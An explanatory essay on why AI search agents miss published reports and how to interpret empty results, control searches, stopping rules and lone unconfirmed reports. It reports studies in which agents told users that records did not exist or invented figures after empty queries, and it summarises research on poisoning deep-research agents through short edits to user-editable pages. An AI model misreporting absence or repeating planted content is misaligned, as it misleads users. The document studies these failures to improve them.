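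Exile media can publish what local editors cannot, but they may have their own reasons to exaggerate. Iran International's *Over 36,500 killed in Iran's deadliest massacre, documents reveal* (2026) gives a death toll more than five times the 7,002 deaths HRANA had confirmed in February. HRANA was then investigating about 11,730 more, and confirming them all would have brought its total to about 18,700. Threats to families and hidden burials could account for some of the gap, so HRANA's count does not disprove the higher figure, but an agent should not repeat that figure as established.

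The overlap between the lists would be a better test. If 36,500 people died and the lists were independent, only about 800 of the 4,200 people named by Iran Human Rights should also be on HRANA's list. If 10,000 died, about 2,900 should be. The two groups probably share some sources, which would increase the overlap, so an overlap of only 800 names would support the higher figure, while one of 2,900 would count against it but not rule it out.

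## How a search misses what has been published

An agent can fail to find a report even when nobody suppressed it. Suppose the town's newspaper published six paragraphs about the factory fire the next morning, and the article is still on its website. The agent's search could still miss it for many reasons.

| What goes wrong | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| The search engine has not indexed the page yet | Results about other things |
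| The newspaper bars the search tool's crawler | Results about other things, or a refusal if the agent tries to open the page |
| The article is behind a paywall | A headline and a sentence or two, or a demand for payment |
| The link is dead | An error page |
| The article is in another language or spells a name differently | Results about other things |
| The query uses the wrong words | Results about other things, or an empty list from a database |
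| The article ranks too low | Results about other things |
| The extract in the results stops before the relevant sentence | A result that looks irrelevant, so the agent does not open it |
| The agent's software fetches the page but passes on the wrong passage | Text from the right page that does not mention the fire |

Usually, only the paywall and the dead link leave a visible sign. In most of the other cases, the agent sees the same results as if the newspaper had published nothing.

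### Getting into the index

A search engine builds its index with crawlers, programs that download web pages. No query can find a page until a crawler has visited it. The delay is short for large outlets. In February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots on news the BBC had published the same day, and the best four answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Crawlers probably visit provincial newspapers less often.

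Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away by using a text file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

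Many of these bans apply to crawlers that collect training data, so they don't affect a live search. For search crawlers, the share of sites with bans depends on the sample. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 71% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites bar at least one crawler used for live search. According to Search Engine Journal, 49% bar the one that supplies ChatGPT's search, but 17% bar the one Perplexity uses to open a page for a user. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* found that 16 of 70 publishers fully barred ChatGPT's search crawler. Among the top million websites of all kinds, only about 6% bar such crawlers, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

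An agent's search results are less reliable if reputable sites are harder to reach than misinformation sites. The agent may find a false rumour but not the article that corrects it, or find nothing about a real event that only careful outlets reported.

Blocking matters most when few outlets carried the story. In the BBC test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, perhaps because the BBC restricts AI crawlers. They still answered 90% and 85% of the questions correctly, respectively, because other sites carried the same facts. If only one newspaper carried a story and it blocks the agent, the agent can't find the story on another site. The same can happen with a story in several newspapers if they have the same owner and the same blocking policy.

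It used to be easier to notice when a site had blocked an AI system. In early 2024, the Reuters Institute's *'I'm unable to'* tested requests to ChatGPT for the top headlines from particular news sites. ChatGPT replied with a message such as "I'm unable to access this website" 86% of the time for sites that blocked it and 20% of the time for the others. But those requests named the site. An agent that searches for "factory fire" gets no such message, because the search engine ranks only the pages it has.

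Paywalls and dead links are more visible, but an agent can still misread them. If it receives only the first two sentences of an article, it can't conclude that the article mentions no deaths. A dead link may mean that the publisher moved or deleted the page, or that the address never existed. In a February 2025 test by the Tow Center, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links. An agent that invents an address and gets an error page has no evidence that anyone deleted the story.

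### Why a ranked search hides its misses

Most text search tools score every passage in their index by how well it matches the query and return the top k, where k is often five or ten. An irrelevant passage can reach the top k if it scores higher than the passages left out.

If the index lacks the article about the factory fire, the tool will still return just as many results, perhaps a report of a fire at another factory, the company's home page and an encyclopedia article about the town. A careless agent could take the report of the other fire as confirmation. A more careful one would notice that none of the results is relevant, but might still think it had searched thoroughly because it had read so much.

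*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) measured what agents do when the index they search doesn't contain the answer. The study took 557 questions that an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages could answer, then removed every passage that contained the answer. The search tool still returned its usual number of results. Three of the models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered wrongly about 65% of the time and said they didn't know only 24% of the time. Many of the wrong answers across all the models repeated words from an irrelevant passage.

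Stronger models did not abstain more. Claude Opus 5.5 declined at most 2% of the questions, answered about 41% correctly from memory, and got about half wrong. The true error rates may be somewhat lower because the scoring program sometimes marked correct answers wrong when they were worded differently. An agent checking recent news, such as a fire last Tuesday, would not have the advantage of memory that Opus 5.5 had here. Developers can build tools that report when they find nothing relevant instead of returning irrelevant passages.

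### Other languages and spellings

A report in another language can be in the index and still rank too low to be used. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, tested a system that searched Wikipedia in 13 languages. It collected the 50 passages that best matched a question, then used a second model, called a reranker, to choose the best five. With BGE, a widely used reranker, most of the five were in English or the language of the question. The paper gives their share as more than 70% in one place and around 60% in another.

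Better evidence was often among the other 45. When asked who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the language model gave a wrong answer because the decisive passage, which was in another language, ranked tenth and was never shown to it. The researchers also had the system answer each question once per language, using only the passages in that language, and counted only the best answer. The average score rose from 49 to 64 with one language model and from 47 to 61 with another. This exaggerates what better ranking could achieve, because the system got several attempts at each question. Still, the reranker's scores were only weakly related to the quality of the answers, so the ranking could clearly be improved.

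The same preference appears before and after reranking. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found that, in the first stage of retrieval, search models generally favour documents in the language of the query but often favour English ones at least as much. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that language models also prefer to cite documents in English or in the language of the query. An agent that searches in English is therefore less likely to retrieve or cite a report in the factory town's own language.

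The problem is worse in some languages than in others. In the BBC test, all six chatbots did worst on Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% for English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots found English pages that gave 10% to 12%. Part of the gap has other causes. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories, and the researchers sent every question from the United States, which may have brought up more English results.

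Even within one language, a name can have several spellings. Chaudhary and Choudhury are two spellings of the same Indian surname, but a search engine that matches exact words treats them as different names. If an agent has only one spelling of the factory owner's name, it may miss every article that uses the other.

### When a database returns nothing

Unlike ranked search, databases select only records that match certain filters, so they can return an empty list. Even if a database has complete coverage, an empty list does not prove that the thing does not exist, because the database may not have recognised a term in the query.

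*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in commercial databases that agents query through a programming interface (API). In a search limited to companies of a certain size, one database of company staff returned 28,417 people when the query gave their rank as "vp" and none when it gave "vice_president". It reported no error in either case, so an agent could easily have concluded that those companies had no vice presidents.

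The researchers then gave 12 language models ordinary tasks that required such queries. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. In 41% of those 94, the agent wrongly told the user that no matching people existed. In 28% it did so without hedging. In 12% it invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". In 11 of the runs the agent tried a different value, but it never found any records.

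The database's description gave only one example of a department, "executive", although the database accepted eighteen terms. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the database listed those staff under a broader category, "it", for information technology, so trying more synonyms for "security" would not have helped. When the researchers added the full list of terms to the tool's specification, failed queries fell from 88 out of 88 to none out of 89.

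A query can also fail without returning an empty list. One query gave the range of company sizes in the wrong format, so the database ignored that filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. Another database accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars, but its description listed only "used" and "new" as conditions. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the agents searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible results for used cars in general.

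The researchers chose filters whose terms the databases had not fully published, so a much larger share of runs ended empty than would in ordinary use. Two other databases returned no falsely empty results. One of them used standard language codes such as "en" and "fr", which every model could already supply. The agents' behavior after an empty result is more informative than how often runs ended empty, because an agent receives the same empty list whatever caused it.

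An agent could make the same mistake with the fire service's log. If the log lists the building as "industrial premises", a search for "factory" will return nothing even though the log is complete, so the empty result is not evidence against the fire.

### Results that are incomplete without a warning

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for similar problems in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases. They call a failure silent when a request seems to succeed but the response is incomplete or misleading, and nothing warns the agent or the user. They checked 198 test cases across 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects each API to the agent. The agent misread the data in only a few cases.

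The test cases targeted suspected faults, so the 91 failures do not mean that nearly half of all requests go wrong. But some of the faults could easily lead an agent to report that a record is absent when it exists. The tool for EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returned at most 1,000 records from a collection of more than 61,000. If an agent searched broadly and did not find a structure in those 1,000 records, it would have checked less than 2% of the collection.

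In another case, the agent's wording caused the problem. It was looking for clinical trials that had violated a US reporting law and searched for "FDAAA 801 violations", which returned nothing. The search term that worked was "FDAAA 801".

ClinicalTrials.gov displays "No Results Posted" when a trial has no posted results, but the agent's tool returned only an empty field. The agent could not tell whether the site reported no results or the data was missing, so it would have had good reason to be less certain than someone reading the website.

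The agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable database, but often failed to mention that a list might be incomplete. This observation from the audit is informal, but it fits the rest of the evidence, because a shortened list, unlike an error message, gives the agent nothing to report.

### Passages the agent never sees

Even when a search finds the right page, the agent may not read the right part of it. Many systems give the model a short extract instead of the whole page, to save space in its context. The software that chooses the extract can leave out the only sentence that addresses the claim.

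*Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 370 passages that supported the answers to difficult research questions, all from pages the search system had already retrieved. The system showed the agent 41.4% of the passages straight away and another 15.9% after later searches, but never showed it the remaining 42.7%.

That figure overstates how much useful evidence the agent lost. The system chose only one passage from each page at a time, so if a page had two supporting passages, it had to leave one out. The missing passage may have repeated something the agent already knew. The agent ended up with no supporting passages for only seven of the 92 questions that had them.

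To test whether the omissions mattered, the researchers replayed 55 searches and replaced an extract with a supporting passage from the same page. In 30 of the searches, the original results had included no supporting passage. In those cases, the replacement raised the share of correct answers from 63% to 80% and cut the average number of further searches from 10.7 to 3.9. In the other 25, where the agent had already seen some supporting evidence, the share of correct answers stayed at 88%.

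The accuracy gain is uncertain because it came entirely from one of two groups of questions. The number of further searches fell in both groups, which is better evidence that agents keep searching for things their own software has already found.

A list of the pages an agent has opened doesn't show how much of each page it saw. Suppose a weekly round-up mentions a factory fire in its twelfth paragraph, but the software passes the agent only a passage about the town's budget. The agent can truthfully report that it retrieved the page, but it would be wrong to report that the page doesn't mention the fire.

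### How often commercial tools miss news

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search tools in February 2025. Researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

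Most of the tools seldom indicated that they had failed. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered, although none of the publishers blocked its crawler. ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper allowed OpenAI's search crawler and the newspaper's owner had a partnership with OpenAI.

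These results are almost two years old, and newer tools do much better on a different task. In the BBC test of February 2026, chatbots answered 2,100 questions about the day's news in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. Each question came with five possible answers, which made it easier. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. We can't tell from the two studies how much any one tool improved, because one tested finding an article from an excerpt and the other tested answering questions about the news.

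Search failures caused most of the remaining errors. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from finding too little relevant material, and 32.7% from finding a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. Language models assigned these categories and sometimes disagreed, but their disagreement can't explain so large a difference. Related sources are especially dangerous when an agent is checking a claim, because the agent would have no obvious reason to search again.

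A chatbot can guess some answers on such a test, so its accuracy can overstate its search recall. On the North American questions, Grok 4 got about 97% right with search and 51% without it. If it answers correctly whenever its search succeeds, and 51% of the time when its search fails, then its search succeeded about 93% of the time. That is a reasonable first guess at search recall for an event that the BBC's North American service would cover. Recall could be far lower for a fire that only a provincial newspaper reported.

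## Searching so that an empty result is informative

An agent can choose searches that would probably find the town newspaper's report of the factory fire if there is one, and it can test whether they would.

### Planning the search

The agent should start by writing down what would exist if the claim were true, where it would appear and when. It should do this before searching, because afterwards it is easy to excuse a missing report by deciding that the newspaper probably doesn't cover fires. For the factory fire, the list might look like this:

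| If the fire happened, there should be | Where to look | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the call-out | The fire service's log | When the service next updates the log |
| A news report | The town's newspaper | The next day |
| Death notices or news of funerals | The newspaper, local social media pages | Within about a week |
| An official investigation | The labour inspectorate | After weeks or months |

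The best place to start is the source most likely to have recorded the event first-hand, which here is the fire service's log. If the log covers that day, one search may settle whether the claim is true.

The agent should then search local outlets in the local language. It should try each spelling of the factory's and the owner's names, and at least one query that uses neither, such as the town plus the local words for "fire" and "workers". It should also allow for errors in the claim. Early reports often give a different number of deaths. A user who says "Tuesday" may mean the day they read about the fire, so the search should cover several days on either side.

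The agent should search for contrary evidence too. If it only searches for "factory fire three dead", almost everything it could find would favour the claim. It can also look for a denial from the fire service, a sign that the factory was working normally on the Wednesday, or a similar fire elsewhere that someone has placed in the wrong town. Booth (2010), in *How much searching is enough?*, lists looking for the disconfirming case among eight ways to decide whether to keep searching, though he found very little formal evaluation of any of them.

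As it searches, the agent should log each query, the tool and language it used, the time, the results, and how much of each page it read. Without a log, it can easily count the same search twice. Cochrane (2024), which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, recommends documenting searches carefully so that other people can repeat them as closely as possible. It also notes that Google Scholar displays no more than 1,000 results and does not disclose how it selects them. When using a tool like this, the agent should save the results as well as the query.

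### Control searches

In a control search, the agent looks for a comparable event that it knows happened in the same place and week. Suppose the provincial police announced that a bus crash outside the factory town killed four people on the Wednesday. The agent searches for news of the crash using the same tool, language and kind of query that it used for the fire. If it can't find the crash either, its failure to find the fire is only weak evidence that the fire didn't happen.

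Even one control can make a large difference. Suppose it is certain that the newspaper reported the crash and would have reported a fatal fire. The agent thinks it 50% likely that the search engine has indexed the newspaper. If it has, a query finds any given article 80% of the time; if it hasn't, no query will find one. If the fire happened, a search therefore has a 40% chance of finding the report, so finding nothing would lower a 50% belief in the fire to 37.5%.

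If the control search finds the crash, the engine must have indexed the newspaper. Recall for the fire then rises to 80%, and finding no report of the fire lowers the belief that it happened to 17%. If the control search misses the crash, the engine probably hasn't indexed the newspaper. Recall then falls to 13%, and finding no report lowers the belief only to 46%.

The control should be an event that the agent learned of from somewhere other than the tool it is testing, since a tool will always seem to work on events the agent found with it. The event should also be about as newsworthy as the claim, because a search that finds a visit by the prime minister may still miss a factory fire.

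How the agent knows about the control also matters. If it learned of the crash from a police announcement, a failed search could mean that the tool missed the report or that no outlet published one. If it has already read the report on the newspaper's own website, a failed search means that the tool missed it.

### Recall checks in medicine and law

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the studies on a question, have a more thorough version of the control search. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The reviewers collect relevant studies they already know about, preferably found without using the databases they plan to search. They look up each study by its identification number and set aside any that the database doesn't contain. Then they run their real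 query and count how many of the remaining studies it finds.

Looking each study up first shows whether a search missed it because the database lacks it or because the query was badly worded. An agent can do the same by searching for the exact headline of an article it has seen on the newspaper's website. If that search finds nothing, rewording the query about the fire is unlikely to help.

A control search is mainly meant to detect an all-or-nothing fault, such as a newspaper missing from the index, and one or two controls can do that. Lagisz and colleagues warn that a test with only two known studies is not very informative, which is true when the aim is to estimate a percentage.

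Few reviewers report such a check. In samples from 2022, Lagisz and colleagues found it in one in 100 published systematic reviews and one in 100 Cochrane protocols, which are review plans published in advance.

Another check uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both missed, as researchers do to estimate how many deaths are on no list. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, searched a decade of the journal *Diabetic Medicine* for clinical trials, once through the Medline database and once by hand. From the overlap, they estimated that there were 160 trials and that only about two were missed by both searches.

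This worked well because reading a journal by hand is very different from querying a database, whereas two web search engines are much more alike. If the newspaper blocks both crawlers, both engines will miss all its articles, and the overlap between their results will suggest that little is missing. The method also needs some results to compare, so an agent that has found nothing about the fire would have to apply it to the town's other news from that week.

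Lawyers search a fixed collection, such as a company's emails, for documents relevant to a case. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied lawyers who thought their queries had retrieved about 75% of the relevant documents in a collection of 40,000, but the queries had retrieved only about 20%.

One way to catch such errors is to read a random sample of the null set, the documents the search did not return. The sample can be used to estimate elusion, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant. The plaintiffs in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* proposed this kind of sampling, while the defendants preferred to discuss extra search terms only if the plaintiffs had reason to think something was missing.

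Elusion, the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant, can be low even when a search misses most of the relevant documents. Suppose a search of 100,000 documents finds 200 relevant ones, and elusion is 0.4%. The search then missed about 400 relevant documents and found only a third of the total.

A January 2018 court order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), required a stricter check. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, an expert had to judge a mixture of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. The expert did not know which were which, and so could not simply repeat the earlier decisions.

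Random sampling is no use on the open web, because a sample of web pages would almost never include the one report of a provincial fire. But an agent can sometimes read every document its search didn't return. A small newspaper may publish only a few dozen local stories a week, and an agent that reads them all doesn't have to rely on choosing the right query.

### Five queries are not five tests

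Suppose a report of the fire exists and each query has a 50% chance of finding it. If the queries fail independently, five queries will all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). An agent that has run five queries without success might therefore conclude that there is almost certainly no report.

But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the search engine never indexed the page, in which case all five queries fail. The chance of missing the report is then 30% plus 3% of the remaining 70%, or about 32%. If the newspaper would certainly have reported a fire, finding nothing lowers a 50% belief in the fire to 24%. An agent that ignored the indexing problem might have lowered it to 3%.

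More queries barely help. The fifth query reduces the chance of missing the report only from 34% to 32%, and further queries can't bring it below 30%. If a report exists and five queries have missed it, there is a 93% chance that the engine never indexed it, so a sixth query has only about a 3% chance of finding it. The newspaper's own website is a much better place to look, since it does not depend on the engine's index.

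Even the 3% for five independent queries is optimistic, since queries can share other faults. If all five misspell the owner's name, running them all is little more informative than running one.

A different kind of search can find studies that a broader one would miss. *Search strategy development* describes a review of studies on how diseases progress, in which a broader database search would still have missed some of the known studies, so the reviewers needed other methods to find them all.

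### Agents that do not stop

An agent that follows this advice has to notice when a source has stopped being useful and move to another. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents do this. They gave seven agents questions that required two facts, with ten paragraphs to search and a limit of eight actions. In some runs, they made the search tool return paragraphs about something else. They also asked a copy of the agent whether each result was useful, so that they could record the agent's judgment without affecting the run.

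The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right, but on its own it answered only one.

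Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked partly for some models and not at all for others. When the researchers told the smaller models how many actions they had, the models mostly answered only on their last action, and they took twice as long when the limit doubled. But software that forced an agent to answer after five useless results in a row raised the success rates of four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 3 to 10 percentage points, averaged over working and failing sources.

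The agents could often answer from memory because the questions were about established facts, but an agent checking recent news should switch to another source instead. Some agents were also slow to switch. When Zhang and colleagues added a working backup tool, two models switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action.

The threshold of five suits this experiment, where any source that recovered did so within three failures. Real sources may need a different threshold. Stronger models may need less help, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. It was the only model that, to some extent, stopped based on the evidence without being prompted.

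In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half the questions had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained, from 54.7% to 47.7%.

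Most of the benefit came from the first few searches. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 57.4% of all the questions correctly without search and 60.9% with up to three searches. Allowing up to 19 searches brought no further improvement and roughly doubled the cost per correct response. On questions that models got right, the researchers calculated that six models made 70.5% more searches than they needed. The excess was small in absolute terms, since the models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough.

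The kind of evidence the models found made a much larger difference. They abstained at least 89% of the time when all the relevant evidence they retrieved indicated that a question had no answer, and at most 20% of the time when it all seemed to support an answer. Some questions may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable, so the evidence may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to search deliberately for contrary evidence, which made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions.

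### When another search is worth its cost

Before each search, an agent should ask what it would tell the user if the search found something and what it would tell them if it found nothing. If the two answers are the same, it should stop searching.

When the agent is about to say that the fire probably did not happen, another search is useful if it finds a report and prevents a mistake. The search's value is the probability that the fire happened, times the chance that the search would find a report if it did, times the harm the mistake would do. If those are 20%, 50% and 100 units, the search is worth 10 units, and the agent should run it if the effort it takes is worth less than that.

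An empty result can also be valuable. If an agent can't tell whether a fire happened, finding no record of it in a complete fire service log could let the agent answer no. The log is therefore worth more effort than a sixth query to the same search engine, which could not justify that answer.

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested a similar rule on patent searches. A patent examiner needs only one document describing the same invention to reject an application, much as an agent may need only one reliable report. In one setting, where reading each document cost a thousandth of the total at stake, the paper's simplest rule stopped after 3.4 documents on average and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A method designed to find a fixed share of the relevant documents read 2,148 on average and was always right. The simple rule did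 better overall because reading was expensive relative to the stakes, but it would be a poor choice if one wrong decision in nine were unacceptable.

Their formula also undervalues searches of this kind. It multiplies the chance that the next document is relevant by the expected value of learning the truth. When a single document would settle the question, both numbers include the probability that such a document exists, so multiplying them counts that probability twice. In the example above, the formula would give the search a value of 2 units instead of 10, and an agent using it could stop too early.

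Agents are also bad at predicting which searches will help. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) ran agents repeatedly from the same starting point, with and without permission to search. On one set of 400 questions, search raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% but used more than six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The benefit varied widely between questions, yet on a larger set, prediction methods fitted to earlier runs explained less than 2% of that variation. These questions were about Wikipedia articles, not recent news, but the result suggests that agents should rely on a few rough estimates, such as whether the next source covers the town at all, rather than a precise forecast for each query.

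### The factory fire from first query to last

Suppose the user asks on the following Monday about the factory fire, and 40% of claims like this are true. The numbers and findings in this example are invented.

The agent writes its list and checks the fire service's log first. The service updates the log once a month, so the log doesn't yet show any call-outs from that week. The agent notes when the next update is due and goes to the next item on its list.

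It then searches in English and finds nothing. A search like this would have found confirmation of a real fire only 10% of the time, so the probability falls from 40% to 37.5%. Three queries in the local language, with both spellings of the owner's name, return only irrelevant results.

Before giving those three queries any weight, the agent runs its control search for the bus crash and finds no report of that either. It then opens the newspaper's website and sees the crash on Thursday's local news page, but a search for that article's exact headline also returns nothing. The search engine has evidently not indexed the article and may not index the newspaper at all, so the three empty results are almost no evidence against the claim.

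The agent now reads every local story on the website from Wednesday to Monday. None mentions the factory, but one describes a shop fire in which nobody was hurt. A newspaper that reports such a fire would very probably report three deaths. The agent may have overlooked a story, or the factory's owner may have put pressure on the editor, so it estimates a 90% chance that it would have found a report if the fire had happened.

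That lowers the probability from 40% to about 6%. The agent starts again from 40% because the English search was not an independent test. If the local newspaper had missed the fire, the English-language press would almost certainly have missed it too.

Next the agent looks for contrary evidence and finds that a fire killed three workers at a textile factory in another province the week before. That fire could easily be the source of the rumour. The probability is now below 6%, though the agent can't reliably estimate how far below.

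The agent could still try a second search engine, which might have a 10% chance of finding a report if the fire happened. If the probability that it happened is at most 6%, the chance of finding a report is at most 0.6%. If a wrong answer would do 100 units of harm and the search takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, the search is worth at most 0.6 units, and the agent should stop. If the user is an editor about to publish a denial, a mistake might do 1,000 units of harm, which makes the same search worth up to 6 units. The editor could also phone the fire service, which would be better still.

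## One report that no other source confirms

Suppose the agent does find a report of the factory fire on a small local news site, but no other outlet mentions it. The report is evidence for the fire and the other outlets' silence is evidence against it, so the agent has to combine the two.

Say the agent thought the fire was 5% likely before it read the report, which is odds of 5 to 95. It estimates that the site is 100 times more likely to publish such a report if the fire happened than if it did not. The report therefore raises the odds to 500 to 95, a probability of about 84%. The chance that no other outlet would have mentioned the fire by now is 0.3 if it happened and 0.95 if it did not. Multiplying 500 by 0.3 and 95 by 0.95 gives odds of 150 to about 90, so the probability falls to about 62%.

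The second figure is 0.95 rather than 1 because outlets sometimes repeat a false report. Both figures assume that the site has already published its story. Once one outlet reports three deaths, its rivals can confirm them with a phone call, so they are more likely to cover a real fire than they were before. The agent therefore can't reuse the chance of coverage it estimated before it found the report.

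The result depends just as much on how reliable the site is. If it often publishes rumours, it might be only ten times as likely to publish the report if the fire happened as if it didn't. The same lack of other reports would then leave a 14% chance that the fire happened.

Agents tend to trust a lone report too much when the evidence against it is indirect. For the factory fire, that evidence might be only a record of a normal delivery on the Wednesday. Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026) has one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer, plus records such as ledgers and staff rosters from which an agent can work out the right one. *ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), a paper on training search agents, cites *DRNOISE* as showing that a single misleading document can override evidence that takes several steps to piece together. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that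 research agents could adopt false conclusions from material that language models, when asked to check it, had consistently classified as misleading.

### When other outlets' silence should count little

Other outlets have many reasons not to repeat a true report. In the table, every claim has an 84% chance of being true after the lone report, and the chance that no other source confirms a false claim is always 95%. The other figures are invented.

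| Lone report | Chance that others are silent if it is true | Probability after their silence |
|---|---|---|
| A trade journal describes a new standard for valves | 0.95 | 84% |
| A newspaper published a leaked document yesterday | 0.9 | 83% |
| A local site reports the factory fire | 0.3 | 62% |
| A website reported the prime minister's death an hour ago | 0.02 | 10% |

The general press would never cover the valves, so only a lack of coverage in other trade journals could count against that report. Only one newspaper has the leaked document, and its competitors may need days to confirm the story. They can still write that the newspaper has reported it, and for a big story they usually do. If nobody has done so after a week, the lack of coverage is stronger evidence against the story.

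An embargo is an agreement not to publish a story before a set time. If one outlet breaks the embargo, the others may know the story is true and still publish nothing until the embargo ends, so the agent should search again after that. In the first hours after any report, the agent also can't tell whether rival outlets are still checking the story or have checked it and decided it was wrong, so it should search again later.

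Sometimes officials admit only one reporter to an event, such as an execution. No other journalist can then give a first-hand account, so the lack of a second one is not evidence against the report. If fifty outlets carry the story, they are all relying on that reporter.

### "One witness is no witness"

The old legal maxim *testis unus, testis nullus* means "one witness is no witness." The Book of Deuteronomy requires two or three witnesses to establish a matter, and in AD 334 the emperor Constantine ordered judges not to hear a lone witness, however high his rank. Dutch courts still cannot convict anyone on one witness's testimony alone. The rule has a sensible purpose, since witnesses misperceive, forget and lie.

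Its weakness is that it depends only on the number of witnesses, not on how reliable they are. A single report that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the claim's probability from 5% to 84%. Two independent reports that are each only three times more likely if the claim is true raise it from 5% to 32%.

The historian Carlo Ginzburg objected to applying the maxim to history. His example was a massacre of Jews in the Provençal village of La Baume in 1348, which historians know about from one survivor's account. A historian who followed the maxim would have to disregard that account, and this would be more likely to happen with more thorough massacres because they leave fewer witnesses. Lawyers have raised a similar objection about rape, where the victim and the perpetrator are often the only people present. The rules of the international tribunal for the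 former Yugoslavia required no corroboration of a victim's testimony about sexual assault.

Catholic canon law now makes an exception for officials who testify about what they did in office. An agent can make a similar exception for the fire service's log. If the log records three deaths at the factory, the agent doesn't need a newspaper report to confirm them.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a modern version of the maxim in a simulated stream of news. Half of the true claims had only one independent source. A rule that required two apparently separate sources rejected all of those but accepted 57% of the lies that someone had spread in ten copies. The software that detected copies missed about 8% of them, and each missed copy looked like a second source, so a liar could get past the rule more often by making more copies.

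### Many pages, one source

Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that did not get it from the first source. An echo is a copy or paraphrase that adds no independent support. Echoes are common in news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample left out many of the copies and the method could not detect reworded ones.

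They also classified 150 of the matching pairs, with help from an AI system. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material. Eight pairs reproduced a press release, one came from an aggregator, and 27 were false matches. Most of this copying is honest, but an agent that counts each page as a separate source will count one reporter's work several times.

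Other echoes start with a planted falsehood. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies short additions to pages that anyone can edit or comment on. According to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, invented products and companies appeared in 38% to 51% of the agents' reports when the agents retrieved one altered page, and in up to 62% when they retrieved several.

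States can do this on a larger scale. Mika Mustafayev, writing for the public relations firm Qorvis, describes a network of websites that recycled Russian state material. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced the network's construction to a web development firm in Crimea. VIGINUM also saw someone cite one of the sites in a Wikipedia article. An agent that found both the site and the article might count them as two separate sources.

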